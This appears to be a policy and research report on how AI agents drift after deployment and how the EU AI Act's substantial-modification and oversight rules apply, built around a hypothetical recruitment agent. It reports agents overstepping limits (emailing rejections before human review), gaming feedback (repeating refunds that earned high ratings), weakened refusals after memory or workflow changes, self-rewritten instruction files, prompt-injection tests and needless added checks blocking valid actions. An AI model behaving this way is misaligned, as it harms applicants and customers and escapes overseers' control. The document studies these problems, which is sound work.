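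Even the lower rate adds up for an agent with many connections. If each of ten servers independently had an 11.9% chance of changing its entry in a month, the chance of at least one change would be about 72%. Many of those changes would not affect the agent, but someone would have to look at them to find out, or the application would have to accept only tool definitions that someone had already checked.

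*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined changes to the tool definitions themselves across 9,273 versions of 515 servers whose code is public. By the latest version, suppliers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%. The average number of tools per server also tended to rise from version to version. These figures are closer to what an agent encounters than registry entries are, although "modified" again includes rewording. The sample is not random, because the researchers kept only servers they could get to run.

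The same study tested how such changes affect agents. The researchers used a language model to imitate typical updates to 123 servers, and gave agents 201 tasks before and after the updates. GPT-5.4 completed 13.7% less of its tasks with the altered tools, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 14.4% less. New and modified tools caused most of the drop, while removing redundant tools made almost no difference. So adding a tool that looks harmless can make an agent worse at tasks it used to do well. The benchmark measured task completion, and a drop in completion doesn't show that an agent did anything its overseers would have wanted to stop.

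Outside servers also stop working or disappear. Liu, Hu and colleagues checked hosted servers every week for three months, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) cites an audit of 414 servers on the open internet in which 41.6% of the confirmed servers disappeared within three days. When a tool fails, an agent may look for another way to finish the task, which can produce a combination of steps nobody has seen before.

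Finally, a tool's output can change even when its supplier has changed nothing. *ProbeID* (2026) repeated the same tool calls at intervals over 77 days. A tool that reports current conditions gave new readings. Another, which lists the folders it may access, returned a different list because the researchers' own computer had changed. An employer that compares results over time will therefore find many differences that the supplier did not cause.

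### Experiments with agents that change themselves

*Your Agent May Misevolve*, from September 2025, is the broadest experimental study of changes that agents make to themselves. Shao and colleagues use "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that leads to unintended or harmful behaviour. They tested changes to the model, memory, tools and workflow separately, using a different experimental design for each.

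To study changes in the model itself, researchers compared language models before and after training on tasks the models had generated for themselves. The models included Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 70 billion, all from 2024. All of them became less safe on standard tests of harmful requests. In a longer run of 200 training steps, tested every ten steps, safety declined gradually. A separate agent that operates a computer avoided phishing websites before its self-training but clicked on them afterwards.

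The study's best-known result comes from its memory experiment, in which a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a 2025 model, worked through a set of ordinary software repairs three times and saved summaries of what had worked. The researchers then gave it 160 requests for malicious code. The agent refused 99.4% of them without the memory and 54.4% with it, while the share for which it produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. It neither refused nor succeeded on the other 25%. Telling the agent to treat its memories only as references raised refusals to 66.9%, still well below the original level.

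A second memory test, by Shao and colleagues, is closer to office work. It has 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and the feedback they received. In one case, a service agent's history links refunds with high customer ratings. The researchers tested leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with these histories. In more than 60% of the cases, such models repeated actions that had earned good feedback, even though this went against the interests of the customer or the company. None of the models did this without the histories.

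The researchers also let one agent, based on Qwen2.5-72B, accumulate its own history over 100 simulated customer conversations. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, then deteriorated abruptly. Shortly before that, according to the logs, it had granted one unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. A review at round 50 would have found nothing wrong. The result comes from a single run with ten test questions at each check.

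In a test of how safely agents create and reuse tools, eight models each worked through 25 pairs of tasks. The agent wrote a tool for a harmless first task, such as unpacking an archive, and then met a similar task with a security risk, such as an archive designed to overwrite system files. On average, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely, either because the tool was flawed or because the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks. In another test, the agents had to decide whether to adopt public software in which the researchers had hidden malicious code. The most cautious model refused only 7.3% of the time.

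The workflow experiment began with a single step in which Qwen2.5-72B answered a programming question. An optimisation program then revised the workflow over 20 rounds to improve the answers. The winning version generated three answers and selected or combined the best. Refusals of malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, although the change looked harmless. The selection step tended to pick the most detailed answer, which for a malicious request was often the most harmful. The original agent was already weak at refusing such requests, so the result is better evidence that a quality check can backfire than of how large the effect would be in a well-protected system.

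### Follow-up studies on newer models

The models in that study are now at least a year old. Shanghai AI Laboratory, where several of the study's researchers work, repeated the memory and tool tests on eleven newer models, and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. In the customer service cases, ten of the eleven models gave unsafe responses 90% to 100% of the time with the memory, and almost never without it. The exception, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave no unsafe responses in any of the four areas. The effect therefore depends on the model, and newer models are not automatically safer, since GPT-5.2 went from 0% unsafe responses without the memory to 100% with it.

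The sales cases are harder to interpret. Ten models already responded unsafely in 40% to 80% of these cases without any memory, so only part of the later rate of unsafe responses is due to the stored experience. Each area also had only ten cases, so a single case moves a result by ten percentage points.

In the tool tests, between 24% and 56% of the reuse tasks ended unsafely, as did between 82% and 95% of the attempts to use infected public software. A written reminder to be careful helped some models much more than others. With infected software, it cut Gemini 3 Pro's unsafe rate from 95% to under 3%, but Seed-OSS-36B's rate was still 89%. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reused self-made tools, its unsafe rate was 40% with or without the reminder.

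One experiment in the same report found that agents can also become more resistant to attack after deployment. The researchers let agents built with OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Some of the agents rewrote the files containing their own basic instructions. The researchers gave one of these rewritten files to four models and tested them with 30 malicious instructions hidden on web pages. Each model fell for the same number as before or fewer. Qwen3-32B, for instance, went from 53% to 33%. About a third of the most popular posts on the network discussed safety, which probably explains the improvement and suggests that how an agent changes depends heavily on what it reads.

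Zhao and colleagues, a largely separate group, tested whether harmless experience alone can make agents less safe. After seven models completed ordinary tasks on websites or in a simulated household and saved their experience, all seven complied with harmful requests more often than before. GPT-4o's rate on one web test rose from 37% to 50%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 17% to 23%. To check whether longer prompts were the cause, the researchers replaced the memories with additional instructions of the same length. Rates then stayed near their original level, at 38% for GPT-4o and 17% for Claude. This is strong evidence that the content of the memories is responsible. The memories record completed tasks, and they seem to push the model towards acting.

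Saving examples of refusals reduced the problem but made the agents refuse legitimate tasks more often. The longest runs covered a little over 800 steps and showed no recovery.

Agents can also lose abilities as they adapt. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, let GPT-5.1 rewrite an agent's workflow to handle difficult airline, retail and telecom requests. The workflow became longer and gained extra checks, some of which rejected valid actions. Afterwards the agent completed 41.8% of simple requests, compared with 52.8% for a version constrained to preserve its earlier behaviour. The effect was much smaller for memory, with an average loss of 2.3%. Instructions for use can therefore omit what the agent has learned to do and include what it no longer does well.

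### From test agents to high-risk use

None of these experiments involved an agent in real high-risk use, and most did not measure what a recruiter would worry about. A refusal rate for malicious code shows how an agent responds to malicious requests. It does not capture the harm to an applicant with a career break when the agent carries out an ordinary request slightly unfairly. Shao and colleagues list the amplification of social biases among the outcomes they did not test.

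The refund cases are the closest parallel. A recruiter's approval, like a customer's rating, shows the agent which outputs people liked. An agent with a memory of approved shortlists could plausibly learn to produce more like them. But the researchers wrote most of the refund histories by hand to contain a misleading pattern. The results therefore show how models respond once such a pattern is in memory, but not how often one forms in an employer's records.

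The agents also differ in design. Lin and colleagues call an agent self-evolving only if it changes in response to some measure of success, keeps the changes between sessions, and decides for itself when and what to change. An agent that only saves every approved shortlist does not meet this definition. The memory experiments are still relevant to it, because the model reads the saved material either way, but the results on self-written tools and self-designed workflows probably are not. A provider of a high-risk system can also avoid much of the problem by giving the agent no long-term memory and no way to run its own code. No study cited here measures how many providers do this.

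The tests also did not include a reviewer with the powers that Article 14 requires. They recorded what an agent did or tried to do on its own. A recruiter would prevent some of the unsafe actions from taking effect, but one who sees only the shortlist could not stop an email. The newest models in the self-change experiments date from December 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 differed enough that it is risky to apply an average to any other model. To find out whether the shortlist memory has changed the scoring, a provider would have to test its own agent with the memory built up over a year of use.

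## When a change requires a new assessment and who must act

The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". After any other change, the first assessment stays valid, but the provider must still keep the system compliant. An older agent comes under the high-risk rules if its design changes significantly once those rules apply, and Recital 177 treats such a change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. For example, connecting an email tool to an older recruitment agent in November 2027 would not bring the agent under the rules, but connecting it in December might.

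### The conditions in the definition

Under Article 3(23), a change is a substantial modification only if it was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 3*) and either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose that the provider assessed.

Whether a provider foresaw a change depends on its own documentation. A provider that wrote "the employer may later switch on an email tool that sends this acknowledgement" foresaw one specific change. Wording such as "the agent may gain further integrations" could cover almost any change without assessing it, and the Act does not say how specific a plan has to be. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper by Daniel Schnurr for the Brussels think tank CERRE, observes that providers therefore have a strategic choice. A broad first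 assessment takes more work before release, but it leaves fewer later changes for the provider or its customers to reassess.

The word "affected" is also vague. It makes more sense to treat compliance as affected when the old evidence no longer shows that the system complies than only when the system no longer complies, because a new assessment of an unlawful system would have little purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page gives a lower threshold, a change that "may affect" compliance, with a new operating system as an example. Courts use recitals to interpret an article but not to override it, so lawyers can reasonably start from different thresholds.

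CERRE tests the definition on a retailer's hiring tool, which the vendor assessed for ranking external candidates for entry-level jobs. The HR department starts using it for internal promotions, feeds it attendance records and adds a function that analyses video recordings of candidates. Together these changes are likely to be a substantial modification. The paper finds it harder to classify four smaller changes:

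- The retailer uses the tool for all its vacancies, without new data or functions.
- The HR department retrains it on the latest twelve months of applications, and its accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups.
- The HR department changes the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's own settings page.
- The vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer version, which significantly changes the tool's accuracy.

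Moving an AI agent from one high-risk use in Annex III to another probably changes its intended purpose. It is unclear how far its use can expand within one category, such as from shop assistants to managers, before the intended purpose changes.

Article 96 of the Act requires the European Commission to publish guidelines on substantial modification but sets no date. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) points out that the draft guidelines of May 2026 deal only with classification. In June, CERRE still described the guidelines on modification as forthcoming, and the Commission does not appear to have published them by early December 2026.

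### Planned changes and systems that "continue to learn"

Article 43(4) has a special rule for systems that "continue to learn" after release. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, changes to such a system and its performance are not a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Annex IV requires a detailed description of these changes and of the technical solutions that will keep the system compliant.

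Gaining a tool without retraining probably does not mean that an agent "continues to learn". Recital 128 explains learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". Connecting an email server does not fit, because an administrator does it and it adds a function instead of changing how the agent performs an existing one. An agent that writes its own tool is a harder case, because it adapts automatically but the tool may add a new function.

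The memory of approved shortlists fits the recital much better, because the agent's past work changes how it scores applicants and nobody decides on each adjustment. A lawyer could object that engineers usually reserve "learning" for changes to a model's parameters, and that the recital also refers to changes to "the algorithm", which stored notes do not alter. The wider reading, which includes stored notes, still seems better because the recital's explanation is about how a system carries out its functions and does not mention parameters, though no court has ruled on it.

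A provider that plans for a new tool may not need the special rule in Article 43(4), because the definition in Article 3(23) already excludes foreseen or planned changes for every high-risk system, whether or not it learns. For example, the provider could assess the recruitment agent with an email tool that sends only acknowledgements, deliver it with the tool switched off and let employers switch it on later. The definition does not support treating systems that don't learn more strictly, even though this reading could make Article 43(4) seem redundant. More plausibly, Article 43(4) resolves a doubt about learning systems, whose providers can plan how the system will change but cannot list every result. In return, it requires the provider to determine the changes in performance as well and to document them.

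If a system continues to learn, Article 15(4) requires its developers to eliminate the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, or to reduce that risk as far as possible. A provider that claims the exemption for the shortlist memory would therefore also have to show how it keeps past shortlists from skewing new scores.

### The Blue Guide's test for software

The concept of substantial modification comes from EU product law, which covers goods from toys to pressure vessels. The European Commission explains this law in a non-binding handbook, the Blue Guide, and added a section on software in 2022. Nannini and colleagues summarise its test for software changes. The changed product counts as new if all three of these conditions hold:

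1. The update modifies the product's original functions, type or performance, and the initial risk assessment did not anticipate this.
2. The nature of the hazard has changed or the level of risk has increased.
3. Someone makes the modified product available on the market or puts it into service.

The person who made the change then takes on the manufacturer's duties. CERRE also notes that, under the Blue Guide, updates can count as maintenance if they do not affect compliance, and nobody has to repeat tests on aspects that the change does not affect. If the same approach applies to AI, an employer that reassesses a recruitment agent because of its email tool does not have to retest how the agent reads CVs.

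The test suits a software release, which has a date, an author and a previous version for comparison. An agent whose memory grows with every shortlist changes slightly each week, without a clear date, author or previous version. Nannini and colleagues call this mismatch the deepest structural tension in the current rules. They ask when the "modification" happened, and whether anyone has made the product available again if the same installation keeps running.

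Article 43(4) of the AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, even if the current deployer keeps using the system. It doesn't settle when gradual changes call for one. Suppose the agent's scores for applicants with career breaks fall by a tenth of a point each month. No single month's drop would justify a reassessment, but after two years the difference might decide who gets an interview.

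CERRE suggests that regulators could require a periodic check on whether small updates have together become substantial, while acknowledging the extra burden. Arguably, the law already requires this comparison, because Article 3(23) measures a change against the *initial* assessment rather than the most recent version, although its use of "a change" in the singular counts against that reading. CERRE also warns against a reading so broad that companies stop improving their systems. That concern is reasonable, but Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that gave support or input to the series in which the paper appeared.

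Until the AI guidelines appear, companies can borrow a method from the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, which defines substantial modification similarly. CERRE describes draft guidance under that law for judging whether an update opens new routes of attack or changes the likelihood or impact of a known risk. A provider could ask similar questions about an agent's new tool, but would also have to ask about bias and human oversight, which the cybersecurity law does not cover.

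### Anticipated adaptation, continued learning and emergent drift

Nannini and colleagues divide changes to an agent in operation into three cases. In anticipated adaptation, which is part of normal operation, the agent chooses tools from a documented list, adjusts to what happened earlier in a session or retrieves documents. These changes are not substantial modifications if the provider foresaw, tested and documented them. In continued learning, the agent updates its model with data from use, which may be a substantial modification unless the assessment covered it. In emergent drift, the hardest case, an agent may discover new uses for its tools, combine them to go beyond its documented tasks, build up a memory that changes its behaviour across sessions or find ways around oversight.

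Connecting a new server fits none of these cases, because it is a deliberate change that an administrator makes from outside. The paper also treats retrieval as anticipated and long-term memory as a source of drift, although both work by adding stored text to the prompt. This distinction makes sense if it depends on what the provider tested, since a provider can test an agent with a fixed set of documents but not with a memory that customers have yet to fill.

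For emergent drift, Nannini and colleagues argue that providers need records of the tools, memory and rules in force at each moment. Agents vary from run to run, so without these records a provider cannot tell ordinary variation from a lasting change. The provider then cannot show that the agent remains within its assessed limits or meets the requirements on oversight, accuracy, robustness, logging and monitoring. They conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot be placed on the EU market, and call this "the current legal position, not a future regulatory risk".

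The paper is wrong about the timing. When it appeared in April, the requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council have since postponed them.

A more fundamental objection is that the Act does not require a provider to trace every shift. It allows some remaining risk, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and defines AI systems as ones that may adapt after deployment. A provider can also monitor results without knowing their causes. It could run the same five hundred test applications through an employer's agent every month and compare the scores of applicants with and without career breaks. That would reveal a harmful shift even if nobody knew which of the sixty stored shortlists had caused it.

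Nannini and colleagues could answer that drift is traceable if a test reveals it, and that their concern is with providers that cannot detect deviations at all. That is fair, but it limits their conclusion to providers with no adequate way of checking the behaviour that matters. The conclusion is sound for those providers. Article 72 requires them to evaluate continuing compliance, and their plan for doing so is part of the technical documentation, so a missing plan is a defect from the day of release.

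How much checking is adequate remains in dispute. The monthly test would probably miss a new combination of tools that arises only in an unusual task. The paper also reports that validated methods for evaluating agents' behaviour hardly exist yet, so it is difficult for any provider to show that its checks are good enough.

### When an updated system is still the same system

Recital 128 says that a substantially modified system should count as a new AI system, so anyone who applies the rule is making a judgement about identity. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, proposes criteria for that judgement, adapted from a philosophical theory of artefacts by Carrara and Vermaas. Three elements define an AI system on this account:

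- The techno-function F is what the system's designers built it to do.
- The trustworthiness profile P is the set of commitments that define proper functioning, such as accuracy, fairness safeguards and explanations.
- The trustworthiness level L summarises how well the system meets those commitments at a given time.

A system is the same at times t₁ and t₂ if F(t₁) = F(t₂), P(t₁) = P(t₂) and L(t₁) = L(t₂).

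Ferrario applies this to a system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains the system overnight for about a month and adds fairness constraints and a new type of explanation, which describes what would have changed a patient's priority. The hospital's engineers also modify the system, outside the provider's direct oversight. The provider insists that the system is the same because its accuracy is stable, but many clinicians disagree. The new constraints and explanations alter the profile, so under Ferrario's criteria the clinicians are right unless the provider planned these changes in advance.

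The criteria usefully prevent a provider from relying on one headline measure such as accuracy, but taken literally they are too strict, because even a small improvement would produce a new system. Ferrario therefore lets the summary measure tolerate some variation, but the result then depends heavily on the measure's design. If the recruitment agent became better at reading scanned CVs and less fair to people with career breaks, the two effects might cancel out in L. The AI Act doesn't allow that trade-off, because each of its requirements applies separately. Ferrario presents the criteria as a conceptual aid for auditors, not a validated compliance procedure.

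The account also covers two copies of a system at the same moment, which count as the same system only if they share all three elements. Ferrario argues that the Act itself has no criterion for this comparison. The comparison will matter for agents with memory. If a provider sells its recruitment agent to twelve employers, each copy accumulates different shortlists, and after a year a fairness test on one copy may reveal little about the others.

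### The three changes to the recruitment agent

In the year after its assessment, the recruitment agent gained an unrestricted email tool, its search tool began returning only fifty applications, and its memory of approved shortlists altered its scores. Assuming that the high-risk rules apply, the definition gives these results:

| Change | Did the provider plan it? | Does it affect compliance or purpose? | Likely result |
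|---|---|---|---|
| Email tool | No, the file lists no tool for contacting applicants | Probably compliance, because messages bypass the recruiter | Substantial modification |
| Search limit | No | Probably compliance, because most applicants disappear unseen | Open to dispute, because nobody changed the agent itself |
| Shortlist memory | It planned the memory, but perhaps not the shift in scores | Compliance, if the shift makes scoring significantly less accurate or fair | Depends on the limits in the provider's file |

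The email tool probably requires a new assessment because it bypasses the recruiter, and the original assessment relied on the recruiter to stand between the agent and the applicants. All the other tests support the same conclusion. Under the Blue Guide, a mistaken rejection would be a new hazard, and Ferrario would probably find a change of function. The employer's lawyer could still argue that the employer wanted only to acknowledge applications, which the European Commission's draft guidelines treat as a procedural task, and that the agent still serves the first stage of hiring. That argument would be much stronger if the employer had limited the tool to one fixed acknowledgement, because sending that message by mistake does little harm.

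Lawyers are likely to disagree most about the search tool. Some may argue that the agent is the same because its model, code and permissions are the same and only the data it receives has changed. Others may argue that the search was part of the system the provider assessed, since the technical documentation must describe how the system interacts with outside software. CERRE leaves a similar problem open in a hospital example. The provider of a system that estimates surgical risk recalibrates it on newer patients, under a plan it had declared in advance. Two other systems use those estimates, one to suggest anaesthetic doses and one to warn of complications after surgery. Although nobody has changed these two systems, they may now receive inputs outside the range on which their providers tested them.

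Whether a change caused by the shortlist memory requires a new assessment depends on what the provider documented. Suppose the file allows average scores for applicants with career breaks to move by up to two points from the tested baseline. A one-point shift is then a pre-determined change, assuming that memory counts as learning, but a five-point shift is not. CERRE similarly interprets the exemption as covering only changes within the limits of the risk assessment. If the file only describes how the memory works, the provider would have a weak claim to have foreseen a change in scoring. Under Recital 128, the provider should also have assessed such changes, but it tested the system with an empty memory.

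A provider that wins one of these arguments avoids a new assessment, but Article 20 still requires it to correct, disable, withdraw or recall a system if it has reason to think that the system does not comply. If the search tool hides 160 applicants, the provider may have to act regardless of how the change is classified.

### Who has to notice the change

The Act makes both companies responsible for noticing changes. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically, including those that help identify situations that may lead to a substantial modification. The recruitment agent's log would probably show calls to the email tool and search results that always stop at fifty, but somebody still has to notice that 210 people applied. Only a person who compared many vacancies would see the shift in scoring.

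The deployer is closest to these events. Article 26(5) requires it to monitor the system, suspend risky use and, where relevant, pass information to the provider. But the article does not expressly require an employer to report every new connection or permission, and an employer may see an email tool as an ordinary IT matter.

Article 72 requires the provider to use performance data to judge whether the system still complies. Where relevant, this includes analysing how the system interacts with other AI systems. Much of the data has to come from deployers, and the quality of the monitoring will depend on what deployers' contracts oblige them to share. Under the original Act, a binding template for the monitoring plan was due by February 2026. The European Parliament and Council replaced the template with guidance due by 2 September 2027, leaving providers of Annex III systems three months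 to use it before the requirements apply.

The provider of a recruitment agent does its own conformity assessment. It therefore also decides, at least at first, whether a change requires a new assessment, which it would have to pay for. An authority can disagree later, but only if it learns of the change.

Providers also have to decide whether an update needs a new assessment before they test it on real users. CERRE notes that many companies send a random share of users to a new version and compare the results. The Act's exemption for research before release does not cover testing in real-world conditions, though a provider may regard such a trial as research. If the new version is a substantial modification, the provider may need a new assessment for the trial.

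### When the deployer becomes the provider

A deployer that makes a substantial modification becomes the provider of the modified system under Article 25(1). By connecting the email tool, the employer may therefore need technical documentation, a quality management system, a new conformity assessment, an entry in the EU database and a monitoring plan. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, the original provider is then no longer the provider of "that specific AI system", though it remains responsible for the copies at other employers.

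The original provider must help by supplying sufficient technical documentation, explaining known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. The European Parliament and Council added these details in July 2026 and made breaches punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for larger companies. An original provider does not have to help if it clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. The recruitment agent was high-risk from the start, so its provider presumably cannot use this exception.

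These duties help only if the companies know that responsibility has moved. CERRE finds no direct duty requiring a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider. An employer also has a reason not to tell the provider about the new email tool, because the message could be evidence of the employer's own new obligations. The original provider might then keep issuing updates for an agent without knowing which tools it now has.

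Article 25 also covers systems that were not high-risk at first. If a company turns a general-purpose assistant into a tool for filtering job applicants, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The law is less clear if HR staff gradually start using the assistant to compare candidates, or if an agent with a broad goal does so without being asked. CERRE considers the article poorly suited to a purpose that emerges from an agent's own behaviour. Such an agent also has no earlier assessment to compare it with, and so no registered workflow.

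### When an outside supplier makes the change

The company that limited the search to fifty applications is neither the provider nor the deployer of the recruitment agent. Article 25(1) applies to any "other third-party" that makes a substantial modification, so read literally, it could make this company the agent's provider. That would be strange, because the company may not know its search tool is part of a recruitment system. A court would have good reason to say that the company changed only its own product. But then nobody has modified the agent, and there may be no one with a duty to reassess it.

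Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its tools, models or services to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The article does not expressly require suppliers to announce changes, so a careful provider would add a clause requiring notice before a tool's behaviour changes. The AI Office, the Commission department that helps enforce the Act, is allowed, but not required, to publish voluntary model terms for these contracts.

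This duty does not apply to suppliers that offer tools to the public under a free and open-source licence, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. It also does not cover a supplier whose tool an employer connects without telling the provider, unless the employer has itself become the provider. If the search tool is open source, its operator does not need a written agreement with the provider under this article. The provider may then learn about the limit only from its own monitoring, or from a recruiter who asks why a vacancy with 210 applicants has only 50 scores.

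## Why reviewers can miss a capability added later

A recruiter who finds 50 scores for a vacancy with 210 applicants has a clue that the recruitment agent has changed. The email tool may leave no such clue, because its messages do not appear in the scores or the shortlist. A recruiter can review both carefully and approve them for good reasons without learning anything about the emails the agent is sending.

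### The argument

The argument that this can happen even to a careful reviewer has five premises:

1. The agent pauses for review only at steps that someone listed when designing the oversight.
2. A capability added later can take effect before, between or after those steps.
3. The reviewer's screen shows the information that its designers chose for the original workflow.
4. The reviewer's training and the instructions for use describe the original system.
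5. Nobody has an express duty to tell the reviewer about the change.

If all five premises hold, the new action does not trigger its own review, does not appear in the reviews that still take place, and does not come to the reviewer's attention in any other way. A diligent reviewer can then approve every request correctly and still miss it. This is only a possibility, and reviewers may often find out about new capabilities, since one false premise can be enough to alert them.

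Suppose that 210 people apply for a vacancy. The agent scores them, drafts a shortlist of ten and waits for the recruiter to approve it. The employer connected the email tool so that the agent could acknowledge applications, and the agent's instructions tell it to keep applicants informed. The tool accepts any text, so the agent also emails rejections to the 200 people not on the draft. An hour later, the recruiter reads some of the low-scoring applications, adds one of those applicants to the shortlist and approves it. According to the employer's records, the oversight worked, because a person reviewed, corrected and approved the shortlist. But the agent had already sent rejections to that applicant and 199 others before any person had decided their cases.

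The same tool could also affect scoring if the agent marked down applicants who did not answer a request for documents by the next morning. After the approval, the agent might use the tool to invite the eleven applicants on the final list under terms the recruiter never saw.

### Failures of information and failures of attention

Reviewers also miss things that are on the screen, because they are tired, rushed or too trusting. One way to distinguish this problem from a lack of information is to imagine a reviewer with unlimited time who studies everything shown. If that reviewer would still have missed the action, the real one lacked information. The recruiter, for example, could spend a week on the shortlist without finding the emails. Approval fatigue, by contrast, is a failure of attention, and a lighter workload may reduce it.

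People can approve actions that go beyond an agent's task even when they are told what each action involves. In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. In one of the three versions, 34 participants had to allow or deny every action after seeing a plain-language description of it, including the data, recipient or amount involved. They approved 40% of the actions that went beyond the task.

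Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Thirty of the 34 participants allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that action, the approval rate was about 32%. The participants had the relevant facts on the screen, so showing them more information would probably have made little difference. The recruiter, by contrast, was not asked to approve the rejections and might well have refused to send them.

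### Where review starts

Some common software works as the argument assumes. LangChain's *HumanInTheLoopMiddleware*, part of a toolkit for building agents, takes a list of tools from the developer. Before each call to a listed tool, the program pauses until a person approves, edits, rejects or responds to the call. Tools not on the list run without a pause. According to LangChain's guide, the developer can also attach a condition to a listed tool so that only some calls wait for a person. An employer could use this to review emails to outside addresses and let internal ones through, but only if somebody has already added the email tool to the list.

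Strands Agents, another toolkit, offers a component with the opposite default. It sends a person a request about any tool that is not on a list of allowed or trusted tools. With this component, the agent's first attempt to send an email would produce a request, and the blind spot would disappear, provided the request went to someone who understood recruitment. The premise about listed steps therefore holds only for some agent designs.

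Even the safer default can miss changes. Whoever connects the email server may mark its tools as trusted the same day to stop the requests. The default also does not catch the change to the search tool, which was already on the list and kept its name when its supplier limited it to fifty results.

A more general version of the premise comes from philosophy. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that the usual models of oversight assume a system with identifiable points where a person can step in. An agent instead produces a stream of small, low-stakes actions whose combined effect may become clear only afterwards. Their example is an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence, handling dozens of items an hour and declining low-priority requests by itself. If she approved every item, she would lose the benefit of the agent, but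 an occasional look at overall patterns would be too coarse to protect commitments such as confidentiality.

Baum and colleagues propose that people set rules, values and escalation conditions before the agent starts, then inspect what it did and revise the rules for the next round. Reviewers can still miss some capabilities added later, because an escalation condition written for drafts and scores will not cover an email. The repeated inspection is more promising, as long as the person inspects everything the agent did and not only the steps the rules cover.

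### What an approval request shows

The best evidence about approval screens comes from coding agents, which read, change and delete files on a user's computer. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing this access, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack and 83 point out a weakness without showing harm.

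In 31 of the reports, the approval prompt showed the command the agent wanted to run but not what the command would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but a user who approves it authorises whatever code the script contains. The researchers also describe a project with a malicious component that reads the user's login key and changes the computer's settings once the user approves an ordinary build command. Even a user who read that prompt carefully would learn only that the agent wanted to build the project.

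A larger group of 80 reports, which overlaps slightly with the previous one, involved users who had turned on automatic approval and so read no prompts. In this collection, people opted out of review more often than uninformative prompts misled them. The counts are a poor guide to how common each problem is, because 205 of the reports come from GitHub, where people post about problems they have noticed. Users who never learn what a command did will not report it, so the collection probably understates how often uninformative prompts mislead people.

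These cases support the premise about the screen, but their users at least saw a request for the action that caused the harm, while the recruiter in the earlier example sees a request for a different action.

Better displays can help. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back an agent's changes, shows which files each command altered, and lets the user accept or reject the changes at the end. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents that could inspect those effects noticed the damage and undid it. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes. The design works because every file operation passes through one place. It covers only files, so an employer would need something similar for email.

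*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports similar evidence from interviews with 18 software practitioners who use such agents at work and a survey of 115. The practitioners understood agents mainly through what they could see, such as changed files and logs, and were much less sure about what they couldn't see. One said of the helper agents that a main agent starts, "honestly, you can't really perceive that". Another had approved an action and then watched the agent do something different. In the survey, 73% said they fully understood how their agents behaved, yet 63% had doubts about whether agents did what they claimed to be doing.

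These are self-reports from volunteers and may overstate how well people understand their tools. The sample is also favourable, because almost three quarters of respondents look through an agent's changes themselves and two thirds check its logs or reasoning. A recruiter who sees only a shortlist and some scores cannot do either.

### What reviewers know about the current system

Reviewers could make up for a poor screen if they knew that the agent had changed. The philosopher Joshua Hatherley uses the term "update opacity" for cases where expert users cannot say why a system now gives a different output for the same input. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) extends the idea from the model to the system around it, including its data processing, interface and oversight procedures. Users learn over time when they can trust a system and where it tends to go wrong. After an update,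 they may still rely on what they learned about the old version.

Ferrario and Hatherley describe three ways a user can miss a capability added later. The information may not exist, because nobody recorded the change. It may exist somewhere the user cannot reach in time, such as a ticket in the IT department's system. Or the user may receive it in a form that does not help. For example, a notice that the search now returns the top fifty matches by textual similarity is accurate, but a busy recruiter might not work out that 160 applicants are missing from the results.

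The email tool fits the original definition less well, because every applicant may get the same score as before. But the extended definition also covers changes in what an output means to its users. A low score used to mean that the recruiter might still look at the application, but it can now mean that the applicant has already received a rejection.

The AI Act allows many changes without a new assessment, and Ferrario and Hatherley point out that some of these still alter how far people should rely on the system. They argue against telling users about every update, because users would get too many irrelevant notices, and instead suggest thresholds that pick out the changes that matter to each group of users. Their paper is conceptual, so it does not show how often updates mislead people or whether such thresholds would work in practice.

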